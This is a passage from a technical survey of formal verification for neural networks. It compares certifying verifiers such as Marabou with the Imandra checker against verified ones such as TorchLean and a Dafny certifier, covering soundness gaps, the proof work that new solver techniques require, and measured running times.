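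The query whether y can lie in [0.5, 5] is SAT, since y = 1 at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Suppose a certificate wrongly gives [−1, 0] as the interval of z2 and marks the neuron as inactive. Lean then computes f2 = 0 and y = −2·x1 − x2, which is never above 0. The documented acceptance rule would not reject this certificate, and a user who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the query is UNSAT.

TorchLean's *IBPNodeCert* documents a separate checker that fixes this problem by recomputing each interval from the intervals of the parent nodes. It would get [−1, 1] for z2 and reject the file. Running both checkers protects a user from invented intervals, but rules out certificates for neuron splits. To support splits, TorchLean would need a certificate that states each sign as an assumption and a checker that confirms that the opposite case also has a proof. The Imandra checker does this for Marabou's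 trees.

Another obstacle is that TorchLean's certificate records only the phase, whereas β in the original α,β-CROWN is a set of multipliers that feed the condition from a split into the bound. In the active case of the example, y equals x2 − 4·x1, which can be as low as −4 on the whole square. The split also requires x2 − x1 ≥ 0. Subtracting x2 − x1 from y with multiplier 1 gives y ≥ −3·x1 ≥ −3. Without the multiplier, Lean could not reproduce this better bound.

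### Which parts have a soundness theorem

TorchLean's strongest result, *End-to-end IBP soundness*, covers interval bound propagation (IBP) when Lean computes the intervals itself, so it needs no certificate or other input from a solver. It guarantees that, over the real numbers, every node's true value lies in its interval for every allowed input.

According to the manual, the theorem applies only to graphs built from inputs, constants, detach nodes, addition, subtraction, elementwise multiplication, linear layers, multiplication by a stored weight matrix, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine. This covers fully connected ReLU networks. Convolution and softmax aren't on the list, although TorchLean has programs that compute bounds for networks that use them. Lean can run such programs even if no theorem proves their bounds correct.

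For node certificates, TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* proves a more general statement.

**Certificate theorem.** Suppose a bounding rule is sound for every node in the graph, and each node's claimed lower and upper functions are the ones the rule computes from the claimed functions of the node's parents. Then, at the given input, every node's value lies between its claimed lower and upper functions.

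The proof is an induction like the one for the IBP network theorem, but it goes through the nodes of the graph, parents first.

The theorem doesn't fix the bounding rule, so plain CROWN, the version with slopes and the version with phases can all use it. But it requires the rule to be sound, which must be proved separately for each version. TorchLean has such soundness theorems for the rules with slopes and phases. TorchLean's *Scalar soundness for α/β-ReLU relaxations (over ℝ)* shows that, for a single ReLU, they require the value before the ReLU to lie in the given interval, the phase to fit that interval, and the slope to be between 0 and 1. The false certificate above fails the first condition at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where z2 is 1 and the interval ends at 0, so the theorem, though correct, doesn't apply.

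The theorem is also about exact real numbers, whereas the program that reads certificates uses floating-point numbers and a tolerance. A file that the program accepts is therefore checked in TorchLean's sense, but its conclusion is proved only if the theorem's conditions hold exactly. TorchLean's developers say that connecting the floating-point program to the theorem needs a separate proof.

### Leaf files and missing boxes

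The other kind of file comes directly from a branch-and-bound run of α,β-CROWN that splits the input region. For each final box, it lists the box's limits, lower bounds and the thresholds those bounds must exceed. For query B, the file could give −1 as a lower bound on −y, with a threshold of −1.6. The file has no field for the signs of neurons, so it can't represent a neuron split.

According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean checks that each box lies inside a larger box called the root, that at least one lower bound exceeds its threshold in every leaf marked as verified, and that the lists have matching lengths. Lean does not recompute the lower bounds, which are the most important numbers in the file, but assumes they are correct. The file doesn't fit on the scale of hints because it contains the solver's conclusions but no evidence that a checker could use to confirm them.

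Lean also does not check that the leaves cover the input region. The exporter makes this worse by computing the root from the smallest and largest limits of the leaves it has written, instead of copying the region from the query.

The four boxes in the table above show the consequence. Suppose the query is whether y can lie in [0.6, 5], which is SAT because of the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Three of the boxes have an upper bound on y of at most 0.5, so they pass. The box that contains the counterexample has an upper bound of 1, so it can't pass. If a bug leaves that box out of the file, the other three together still span 0 to 1 in both dimensions, so the exporter computes the full square as the root. Every number in the file is correct and all of Lean's tests succeed, even though a quarter of the region is missing.

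If the exporter left out both boxes with x2 above 0.5, the root would shrink to half the square. A user could notice this by comparing the root with the query, but could not detect the single missing box that way.

Recomputing the bounds in Lean, which the manual mentions as a possible extension, would fix the unsupported numbers but not the missing boxes. To catch missing boxes, the file would have to record how the solver split the region. The trees for the Imandra checker can already record this as single-variable splits. If a box is missing, a checker that starts from the query's own region and follows the splits will reach a branch that has no proof.

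## Adding solver techniques and maintaining the proofs

A checker can confirm only the kinds of steps it has rules for, which is why TorchLean can't yet confirm a proof that splits on a neuron. Developers keep adding techniques to their solvers, and how much proof work follows depends on what they change:

- A new heuristic makes a different choice among steps that are all valid, such as which neuron to split.
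- A new data structure stores the same information in another form, such as a matrix instead of a list.
- A new inference rule reaches conclusions that the old rules could not, such as a tighter bound.
- A new layer type lets the solver accept more networks.

| Change | Work for a certifying verifier | Work for a verified verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | None | None, if the theorem holds for every choice |
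| Data structure | None, unless the checker changes too | A proof that the new structure gives the same results |
| Inference rule | A translation into steps that the checker knows, or a new checker rule with a proof | A proof of the rule |
| Layer type | A translation into known constraints, or a new checker rule with a proof | A definition of the layer, a bounding rule and a proof |

### Heuristics

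Isac and colleagues note that splitting heuristics vary from tool to tool. A certificate records which neuron the solver split but not why, so the same checker can serve all of these heuristics.

A verified verifier can have the same freedom, as the splitting loop for interval bound propagation (IBP) showed. A developer can make this explicit by passing the heuristic to the program as an argument h:

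**Theorem.** For every function h, every limit n and every box X, if verify(h, n, X) returns UNSAT, then X contains no counterexample.

The induction is the same as before, and the heuristic h could even be a neural network trained to pick good splits. The heuristic must return a value of the right type and change nothing else. A function in Isabelle can only return a value, but a C++ heuristic with a faulty pointer could overwrite a stored bound.

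The same approach works for the slopes in linear relaxation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ program that starts from a standard slope for each uncertain ReLU and improves it by gradient descent. Since any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, a verified program could replace any number outside this range with the nearer endpoint, and its theorem would hold whatever the optimiser returned. Without this step, a slope of 1.2 would give the false bound f2 ≥ 1.2 at z2 = 1, where f2 is 1.

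The developer has to plan for new solver techniques when stating the theorem. For example, if a proof relies on the program always splitting the widest input, switching to a better heuristic would require a new proof.

### Data structures

Changing a solver's data structures doesn't affect its checker, but changing the checker's own data structures requires new proofs. The Imandra checker stores bounds and weights in lists, because lists suit proofs by induction. Desmartin and colleagues expect that maps, which can leave out zero entries, would make it considerably faster. Switching to maps would require new versions of their many auxiliary lemmas about reading or replacing the n-th entry of a list. The usual way to limit this work is to prove that each new operation returns the same value as the old one. The main theorem then carries over, as it does between the list and matrix versions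 of Brucker and Stell's networks.

In a verified verifier, every structure that contributes to the answer needs such a proof, which can depend on details such as processing order. Luna computes bounds by going backwards from the output and adding up, for each node, the coefficients that arrive from all the nodes that use it. It processes a node only after all of these coefficients have arrived, because otherwise the bounds could be wrong. In the example network, the lower bound on y = 2·f2 − f1 receives nothing from f2 if f2's slope is 0, and −2·x1 − x2 from f1. If the program evaluated the bound before the contribution from f1 arrived, it would conclude that y is at least 0, although y is −3 at x1 = x2 = 1.

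### An inference rule that avoids a split

The upper line of linear relaxation, which settled query B (can y lie in [1.6, 5]?) without a split, is an inference rule with a short soundness proof.

**Upper-line lemma.** If l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u, then ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

*Proof.* If z ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0, and the right-hand side is not negative because z ≥ l. If z > 0, then ReLU(z) = z. Multiplying both sides by u − l and cancelling u·z leaves (−l)·z ≤ (−l)·u, which holds because −l is positive and z ≤ u.

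For z2 in [−1, 1] this gives f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. The verifier then replaces neurons in y step by step:

| Replacement | Expression that is never below y | Its largest value by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2·f2 − f1 | 2 |
| f2 by its upper line | z2 + 1 − f1 | 2 |
| f1 by z1 | z2 + 1 − z1 | 2 |
| z1 and z2 by the inputs | 1 − 3·x1 | 1 |

Only the last expression settles query B, because x2 occurs in both z1 and z2 and cancels when the verifier combines them.

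To use this rule, a verified verifier needs the upper-line lemma. It also needs a lemma proving that, when computing an upper bound, the program may replace each neuron with positive weight by its upper bound and each neuron with negative weight by its lower bound. If the program previously used only IBP, its network theorem must also change to bound each neuron between two linear functions instead of two numbers. A program that already handles linear functions needs only the upper-line lemma, which takes a few lines.

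The developer of a certifying verifier could avoid changing the checker by translating the argument into splits. When z2 is inactive, f2 is 0, and when z2 is active, f2 equals z2. The line lies above f2 in both cases, so a tree with one split on z2 can replace the line. But each further line may need another split in every branch, so a proof that uses the lines of 30 neurons could turn into a tree with 2^30 leaves, more than a billion.

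It is better if the checker accepts the line itself. In Marabou's encoding, it could be a sixth equation:

½·z2 + ½·e − f2 − s = 0.

The variable e has both bounds equal to 1 and supplies the constant. The variable s, which is at least 0, is the gap between f2 and the line. With weights (−1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2), the six equations add up to

e − 3·x1 − a1 − y − 2·s.

The maximum is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so one leaf with six weights proves query B.

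The code for weighted sums stays as it is, but the checker must confirm that z2 and f2 in the new equation belong to the same ReLU, that s is a new variable, and that the coefficients come from bounds on z2 that hold at this point in the tree. If the checker accepted a false bound on z2, it could exclude a real input, as could happen in the leaf problems of Duong and colleagues' checker.

The checker's soundness proof now also needs the upper-line lemma and a step showing that the additional equation removes no solution. The two routes therefore require nearly the same mathematics for this rule, but differ in when it must be finished. The developer of a certifying verifier can release the faster solver at once and have it write longer proofs until the checker supports the rule. A verified verifier can't base an UNSAT answer on the rule until the proof is finished, although it can use unproved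 bounds to choose its splits.

### Bound-tightening lemmas and cutting planes

Marabou has its own way to use a ReLU constraint without splitting. In query B, equation 3 implies that f2 is at least 0.8. Since f2 is positive, the neuron must be active, so a2 is 0. With this bound, the weights (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) that previously closed the active leaf give −0.6 at the root, so one bound-tightening lemma replaces the split.

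To accept the lemma, a checker must confirm that the weights (0, 0, −½, 0, 0) justify f2 ≥ 0.8, that f2 and a2 belong to the same ReLU, and that "f > 0 implies a = 0" is one of its rules. It may then use the new bound only at that node and in the subtrees below it.

Desmartin and colleagues implemented these lemmas in Imandra but have not yet proved the implementation sound. In their published checker code, every node of a proof tree has a field for lemmas, but the function that checks the tree ignores it. The missing proof would show, for each tightening rule, that every solution within the old bounds also lies within the new ones. It would resemble the existing proof about splits, but with only one branch. The proof would be worth having because Desmartin and colleagues consider the lemmas key to handling larger queries. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* likewise notes that, in proof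 production generally, developers disable any optimisation the proof format doesn't support, which makes the verifier slower.

Cutting planes are linear inequalities that hold for every real run of the network but rule out some solutions of the relaxed problem. In the example, f2 ≤ x2 is a cutting plane because f2 is 0 when the neuron is inactive and x2 − x1 when it is active, and both x1 and x2 are at least 0. This cut also settles query B, since y is then at most 2·x2 − (2·x1 + x2) = x2 − 2·x1, which never exceeds 1.

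A small proof tree with one split justifies this cut. A checker could therefore accept any cut that comes with its own tree, however the solver found it, and apply the cut at every leaf. A cut found below a split would hold only in that branch. A verified verifier would instead need a theorem about each family of cuts that it can generate. The checker for bare trees by Duong and colleagues avoids the issue by trusting Gurobi, including any cuts that Gurobi adds internally.

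### Proofs about a smaller network

Network abstraction replaces the network with a smaller one whose outputs include all the original outputs. If the smaller network can't produce a forbidden output, neither can the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* describes a way to certify this kind of argument, using Marabou as the verifier and CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, for the abstraction. CORA removes neurons with similar bounds and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval.

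In the example, the solver could remove the first neuron. Since f1 lies in [0, 3], its contribution −f1 lies in [−3, 0], and the smaller network computes

ŷ = 2·f2 + p, with p anywhere in [−3, 0].

For every input, y is one of the possible values of ŷ. Query A, which asks whether y can lie in [4, 5], is UNSAT for the smaller network because ŷ is at most 2. For query B, the smaller network reaches 2 at x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and p = 0. The real network gives 1 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the solver has to restore some of the removed detail and try again.

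The certificate has two independent parts. One proves that the query about the smaller network is UNSAT. Marabou can already produce this part, because p can be encoded as an additional input with its own bounds. For query A, the equation 2·f2 + p − y = 0 is enough, because its left side is at most 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 and so cannot equal 0.

The other part proves that the smaller network covers the original. The checker receives both networks, so it doesn't have to select which neurons to remove. It confirms that the remaining weights are copies of the original ones and that each interval equals the removed weights times the bounds of the removed neurons. In the example, the interval is −1·[0, 3] = [−3, 0].

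With this structure, the proposed algorithm can use any verifier to search for a suitable abstraction, and it starts producing a proof only once the smaller network has passed verification. The proofs should also be shorter because they concern fewer neurons. So far the proposal consists of a design and proof rules, with implementation and measurements left for later work.

A verified verifier that used abstraction would need a proof that removing neurons in this way always gives a network that covers the original. The IBP theorem would supply the bounds on the removed neurons, and any heuristic could again be used to choose which neurons to remove.

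### New layer types

Some layers need no new proof about the checker, because ReLUs can express them exactly. The absolute value |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and the larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), so a solver can rewrite a max-pooling layer with ReLUs before solving. The rewriting then needs its own proof, or the user has to trust it.

The alternative is to add the layer to the checker. Isac and colleagues note that their method works for any piecewise-linear function if the solver makes one case for each linear piece. In the Imandra checker, this would require a new kind of split, a rule for updating the bounds and a proof that the cases cover every possibility. Desmartin and colleagues expect this to be fairly straightforward for max pooling and the sign function. The sign function jumps at zero, so no finite combination of ReLUs can express it exactly.

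Smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh are harder because they can't be split into linear pieces. A verifier has to enclose them between lines, and Marabou doesn't produce proofs for these enclosures. If a certificate claimed that a line lies above the sigmoid curve between 0 and 1, the checker would have to confirm an inequality involving the exponential function, which again requires rational bounds that have been proved correct.

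A verified verifier has the same problem when it runs, though its theorem can be simple. Sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying them to both ends of an interval is sound over the real numbers. Tighter enclosures take more work even without proofs. Luna, for example, can compute linear bounds for a sigmoid layer but can't yet optimise their slopes. Each new operation in Luna needs a parser, an interval rule and a linear relaxation. A verified version would also need a definition of what the layer computes and proofs for the interval rule and the relaxation.

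The proofs for existing layers stay valid in all of these cases, because the network theorem combines one lemma per layer and doesn't depend on how many kinds of layer there are.

| Technique | Certifying route | Verified route |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron splitting | Proved sound in the Imandra checker | Needs the same proof that the two signs cover every case |
| ReLU bound-tightening lemmas | In Marabou's certificates; implemented but unproved in Imandra | Needs one lemma per tightening rule |
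| Linear relaxation of ReLU | TorchLean recomputes the bounds from the solver's slopes | TorchLean has soundness theorems for the ReLU rules |
| Cutting planes | Need a proof with each cut, or a trusted solver at the leaves | Need a theorem for each family of cuts |
| Network abstraction | Proof rules exist, with implementation still to come | Needs a theorem that the smaller network covers the original |
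| Sigmoid and tanh | Outside Marabou's proofs | TorchLean's IBP theorem covers both over the real numbers |

Where a cell states a need, it describes the work involved and doesn't imply that nobody has attempted it.

### Is direct verification of a mature verifier infeasible?

Farkas' lemma took nearly 200 lines to prove in Imandra, compared with a few on paper, which gives some idea of the effort one such proof takes. But a proof's length is a poor guide to the work of maintaining it, which depends on how much of the proof breaks when the program changes. Almost any change to a solver will leave a lemma about linear equations intact, but the next optimisation may break a lemma about a particular list.

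Komendantskaya and Desmartin et al. both claim that direct verification would be "close to infeasible", citing the same paper by Marabou's developers and adding no measurements. The claim is an informed judgement by people who know the code, but nobody has tested it by attempting the verification.

There is indirect support for this. Desmartin and colleagues know of no SMT solver verified in a proof assistant, although SMT solvers are older and more widely used than neural network verifiers. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) consider Dafny unsuitable for verifying popular libraries such as auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds. These libraries are large programs in general-purpose languages, with features such as pointer arithmetic, and a proof would first have to separate the mathematics from the rest of the code.

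However, this is an argument against verifying existing code line by line. Much of a mature verifier, including the attacks that look for counterexamples, the splitting heuristics and the search for good slopes, doesn't affect whether an UNSAT answer is correct. A developer could write a new core that computes bounds and combines cases, prove only that part correct, and let it call the rest as untrusted code. The Dafny certifier and TorchLean's native IBP show that such cores are possible for simple methods. A core with the precision and speed of α,β-CROWN would be much harder to build, but the published arguments don't show that it is infeasible.

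Compiler researchers have had the same choice for decades. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. Leroy's team wrote a new compiler with the proof in mind rather than verifying an existing one such as GCC, so CompCert doesn't contradict the claim about mature verifiers. The alternative is to check each compilation. An unproved optimiser transforms the program, and a validator confirms that the result is equivalent to the original. Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy proved such validators correct, including one for an optimisation that reorders instructions. That validator executes both versions symbolically and compares the results, so a developer can change the reordering strategy without changing the proof.

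The CompCert compiler also uses both methods. Unproved code assigns variables to processor registers, and a verified program checks the assignment. Developers of neural network verifiers could divide the work the same way, proving simple steps such as IBP directly and checking the results of complicated ones.

The analogy has limits. A validator compares two programs of roughly similar size, whereas the proof of an UNSAT answer can be exponentially larger than the query. A compiler can also fall back on the unoptimised program if the validator rejects the optimised one, but a verifier whose proof fails must either repair the proof or answer "unknown".

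### Automatic proofs for bounding rules

When a new rule computes bounds, software can do much of the work of proving it sound, although the objection about upkeep assumes that an expert has to write each proof. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presents a small language for such rules, in which a method takes tens of lines instead of the thousands in existing libraries. A tool then tries to prove the rules sound, which takes a few minutes for leading methods. The original version covered arbitrary network architectures up to a bounded size.

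Their 2025 procedure, ProveSound, extends this to networks with any number of layers, each with millions of weights. The developer first states what a neuron's bounds mean, for example that its value lies between two numbers and between two linear functions. ProveSound then checks each operation's rule separately. It represents a neuron and its predecessors by symbols, assumes the predecessors' bounds are correct, and uses an SMT solver to determine whether the rule can produce a wrong bound.

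For the upper line, the solver searches for numbers l < 0 < u and a z between l and u for which ReLU(z) lies above the line. No such numbers exist if the line is correct. If a developer writes the line as u·z/(u − l) + u·l/(u − l), with a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the faulty line gives 0 and ReLU gives 1. The developer learns about the mistake at once and gets an example that explains it.

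Replacing neurons step by step requires a loop, and the developer supplies the invariant that the current expression is never below the value of the neuron being bounded. Every expression in the replacement table for y satisfies this invariant. ProveSound only has to show that one replacement preserves it, so the result holds for every order of replacements and every rule for stopping early. Singh and colleagues treat the order and the stopping rule as settings that trade precision for speed. A developer can tune them without a new proof, as with the splitting heuristic h.

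Such a proof covers the rule as written in the language, and the program that runs may differ from it. The DeepPoly rules published by Singh and colleagues treat a ReLU as active if l > 0 and inactive if u < 0, and use the upper line otherwise. If l = u = 0, the formula for that line divides zero by zero. A later description of the same method avoids this problem by using l ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0.

That description comes from *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025), which presents Neuton, a program that translates ConstraintFlow rules into code that processes whole layers at once. Code like this, when written by hand, can contain mistakes that trigger no error message. Suppose a program multiplies the example's first weight matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1), by the upper slopes 1 for f1 and ½ for f2. Each slope should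 multiply a row, which gives f2 the upper function ½·x2 − ½·x1 + ½. If the program multiplies the columns instead, the dimensions still match, but the function becomes ½·x2 − x1 + ½. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0 this is −½, although f2 is 0, so the bound is false.

Neuton infers the right alignment from the rule, and a proof shows that the translation preserves the rule's meaning. The evaluation ran eight methods on 32 networks, including two methods that earlier work had specified but never executed. Where hand-optimised implementations already existed, the generated code was competitive with them in speed. A developer can therefore change a bounding rule, recheck its soundness and generate new code without writing a proof or a layer-level program by hand.

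For bounding rules, this considerably weakens the objection that proofs are hard to maintain, but ConstraintFlow describes only how bounds pass through a network. A complete verifier also needs proofs about splitting and about combining the results. Automatic proofs like those for bounding rules could also help certifying verifiers, by establishing that a new relaxation is sound when a checker needs to accept it.

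## Running time and problems solved

A user of a certifying verifier pays for the search for an answer, for recording evidence along the way, and for checking that evidence at the end. A user of a verified verifier pays only for the search, but the program can use only techniques that someone has proved sound, and it often relies on slower arithmetic and simpler data structures. Let S be the time an ordinary solver needs for a query, R the extra time for recording, C the time for checking, and V the time a verified program needs for the same query. The certifying route is faster when

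S + R + C < V.

Recording and checking slow the solver down but don't change its proof tree. A verified program with weaker bounds may need a much bigger tree, because each extra level of splits can double the number of leaves. In the example network, interval bound propagation (IBP) needs 11 parts, even with good splits, to prove that y can't reach 1.001, while linear relaxation proves it in one pass without splitting. On a large network, a difference like this can determine whether a program finishes at all, so the number of queries it settles matters as much as its speed.

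Users can also postpone proof checking. An engineer might verify a network hundreds of times during development and check the proofs only for the final version. SAT answers need no proof check, but the solver still has to record evidence on those queries because the answer isn't known in advance.

### Checking Marabou's proofs in Imandra

Desmartin and colleagues measured C for their verified checker on two sets of queries. The first set concerns a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the second concerns a network that steers a robot. They chose these sets because both contain many UNSAT queries that Marabou can solve quickly.

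| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| UNSAT proofs from Marabou | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs under 5 MB, used in the evaluation | 276 | 180 |
| Mean solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Mean checking time, C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Mean checking time, Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues describe the whole process as slowing down by 4.56 to 4.76 times, but these factors are the Imandra checking time divided by the solving time. A checked answer requires both steps, which together take an average of 30.04 seconds for collision avoidance and 32.34 seconds for the robot, or about 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone. By the inequality above, a verified verifier would be faster on these queries if it took less than about 5.6 times as long as Marabou.

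The comparison favors the checker in two ways. The size limit removed 17 proofs from one set and 33 from the other, and larger proofs presumably take longer to check. Desmartin and colleagues also switched off Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas for ReLUs, which their soundness theorem doesn't cover. Marabou might have solved the queries faster with the lemmas on, so the slowdown relative to Marabou's fastest configuration could be greater than 5.8.

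The Imandra checker took roughly 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the first set and 900 times as long on the second. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and the use of lists slow it down, but they haven't measured how much each contributes.

Both explanations are plausible, because exact fractions grow during a calculation and processing the zeros in lists wastes time. With 137 ReLU neurons, Marabou's encoding has more than 400 variables. For each neuron, it includes an equation f − z − a = 0 with three non-zero coefficients, so a list for that equation consists almost entirely of zeros, which a map would leave out. Running the checker once with maps and exact arithmetic, and once with lists and floating-point numbers, would separate the two effects.

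A third cause may be that Imandra spends much of its 25 seconds on something that hardly depends on the proof, such as starting up or preparing the data. The C++ checker took ten times as long on the robot proofs as on the collision proofs, but Imandra took only 8% longer. If both programs spent most of their time on arithmetic at the leaves, these ratios should be more alike. This explanation is only a guess, because an average of 0.003 seconds is too coarse to support a firm conclusion.

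How checking time scales matters for larger queries. Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's checking time is proportional to Marabou's solving time, whatever the size of the network, but say this needs further investigation. Imandra's mean checking time and Marabou's mean solving time were each nearly the same on both sets, so the results fit a constant checking time equally well.

### The cost of recording

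Isac and colleagues measured R, the other source of extra running time in the certifying route. Recording the proof increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7% on the 113 ACAS Xu queries for which it returned UNSAT. The increase is small because Simplex already computes the numbers that a certificate needs, so Marabou mainly has to keep track of where they came from.

Here too, the baseline is a restricted solver. Isac and colleagues had not yet adapted all of Marabou's bound-tightening methods to produce proofs, so they turned off the ones that couldn't. The 5.7% therefore includes the time spent on bookkeeping but not the slowdown from turning off these methods. For a user who would otherwise run Marabou with all its methods on, that slowdown could be the larger of the two.

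Checking with the C++ program took less time than solving, "by a factor of 66.5% on average". This most likely means that checking took about a third as long as solving, for a total of about 1.4 times the solving time. If it means two thirds as long, the total is about 1.7 times. Either way, checking took far longer relative to solving than in the later experiments, where the C++ checker took about 0.5% of the solving time or less.

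The proofs were probably much bigger. The proofs for the 113 ACAS Xu queries had 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of nearly 13,000 each. Each leaf has about 600 weights, so a file listing them all for an average proof would hold almost 8 million numbers and exceed 5 MB even at one byte per number. Unless the format compressed it well, such a proof would have been too large for the Imandra evaluation.

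The time Imandra would take to check proofs of this size is therefore very uncertain. If checking stayed at about 4.7 times the solving time, it would be slow but usable. If Imandra instead stayed 900 times slower than a C++ checker that needs a third of the solving time, checking would take about 300 times as long as solving. The published measurements don't show which estimate is closer.

Failed checks also reduce the number of queries that a certifying verifier settles. Here the checker rejected 16 proofs and confirmed 86% of the UNSAT answers. Settling all 77 faulty leaves with cvc5 took less than 26 minutes in total, which is fairly little time for 16 more answers if the user is willing to trust cvc5.

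### Computing bounds in Lean

TorchLean provides a small comparison of methods on the same queries. George and colleagues took 30 queries about fully connected MNIST classifiers and report these results in *TorchLean*:

| Program | Method | Queries proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | IBP | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear relaxation | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Linear relaxation with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
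| External, on a CPU | Linear relaxation with optimised slopes | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External, on a GPU | Linear relaxation with optimised slopes | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

George and colleagues do not say whether each time is the total for all 30 queries or the average per query. The external results are also unchecked, and George and colleagues accept them as TorchLean results only after Lean has replayed the exported evidence.

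IBP has the strongest soundness theorem of the methods in the table, but it proved none of the properties tested. The theorem is still useful because IBP can succeed on smaller input regions or on networks trained to suit it. However, the result shows that a verified verifier can prove far fewer properties when its soundness proofs cover only a simple method.

The imported slopes cut Lean's running time by more than a third but didn't settle any more queries. Something else must account for the external program's seven additional answers, although good slopes can in principle tighten a bound enough to settle a query that standard slopes leave open. George and colleagues suggest that closing such gaps typically requires splitting or better bounds on the neurons inside the network. A certificate would therefore have to include more than slopes for Lean to confirm all 13 answers.

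The Lean program was 1.7 times slower than the external CPU program when it was given the slopes at the start, a far smaller gap than between Imandra and C++. However, this test used Lean's ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers. The machine carries out operations on these numbers, and Lean's logic cannot be used to reason about the results. The soundness theorems therefore do not cover the arithmetic that produced the six answers.

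TorchLean also has a version of 32-bit arithmetic that George and colleagues defined bit by bit inside Lean, which makes it possible to prove theorems about it there. A separate experiment timed one step in designing a neural controller, a search for states where a stability condition fails. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, and TorchLean with the bit-level arithmetic took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The arithmetic explains only part of the difference, because PyTorch also has highly optimised code for the whole computation. Still, a verifier that repeated such computations for thousands of boxes would be impractically slow.

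Checking can be very fast when the network is simple. George and colleagues exported bounds for a classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits that consists of a single linear layer, so it has no ReLUs to relax or split. The classifier labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 as robust, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average.

### Computing bounds once in Dafny

The Dafny certifier divides its work differently. It spends a long time computing bounds for a network and then needs almost no time for each answer. Tobler and colleagues tested it on a 2021 MacBook Pro with three networks that they had trained for this kind of certification:

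| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |
| Correctly classified | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified robust | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Both correct and certified | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |

Fashion MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each data set has 10,000 test images.

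Once the bounds are ready, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading the input and printing the result. Tobler and colleagues cite median times between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds for other methods on comparable networks. Spread over 10,000 images, the 17 minutes for MNIST add 0.1 seconds per image, and the 19 hours for CIFAR-10 add almost 7 seconds. The method works well for a network that will classify millions of images, but is a poor choice for a handful of queries about a large network.

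The program spends most of the 19 hours bounding the norm of the first layer, a matrix M with one column per input. To do this, it repeatedly squares MᵀM, which for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 rows and columns. One squaring would take 3,072³, or about 29 billion, multiplications of exact fractions, but the program halves this by using the matrix's symmetry. Fashion MNIST has 784 inputs, so each squaring takes about 60 times fewer multiplications. This fits the measured times, which differ by a factor of 57.

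The program could avoid most of this work, without giving up verification, if it started from MMᵀ, which has only 512 rows and columns because M has 512 rows. Each later squaring would then take about 134 million multiplications. This works because a matrix has the same norm as its transpose, a textbook fact that would have to be proved in Dafny or added as another axiom.

The verified program certified fewer images than the earlier, unverified code, with 2 fewer for MNIST, 5 fewer for Fashion MNIST and 30 fewer for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, Tobler and colleagues also attacked the network to find an upper limit on its true robustness. The certified share was 1.72 percentage points below this limit, so at most 172 robust images went uncertified.

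The restriction to simple networks is the larger drawback. On CIFAR-10, the verified program correctly classifies and certifies 35.95% of images, while the best unverified method that Tobler and colleagues cite reaches 78.1% at the same radius with a more advanced kind of network. On MNIST, where simple networks work well, the best unverified result is 95.7%, only 0.3 points higher than the verified program's.

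### Why these results don't give a ranking

The Imandra checker accepted all 456 of its proofs, the Dafny program certified 9,574 of 10,000 MNIST images, and Lean's best method settled 6 of 30 queries. These results do not show that the systems rank in this order.

Desmartin and colleagues used only queries that Marabou had already answered UNSAT, and only those with small proofs. Their success rate shows that Marabou's proofs were good, but it doesn't show that the combined system can settle most queries, because the evaluation excluded any that Marabou couldn't solve. Tobler and colleagues trained their networks so that the certifier's test would succeed on as many images as possible. George and colleagues took properties from a competition-style benchmark, where nobody had adapted the networks to Lean.

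The questions also differ. Marabou's queries set limits on inputs and outputs, while the Dafny program's queries concern all images within a Euclidean distance of a given one. The times cover different work too, since the 8 milliseconds in Dafny exclude computing the bounds and Imandra's 25 seconds exclude the search. However fast it is, the Dafny program is of little use for networks with bias terms.

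A fair comparison would run all systems on the same queries and hardware with the same time limit, and count only answers that come with the promised guarantee. For a certifying verifier, the limit would have to include the time to record and check the proof. The choice of limit could change which system solves the most queries. With a limit of 20 seconds per query, a verifier that takes 5 seconds to solve each query and 25 to check the proof would be credited with none, though all its answers might pass the check given more time.

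### The precedent of SAT solving

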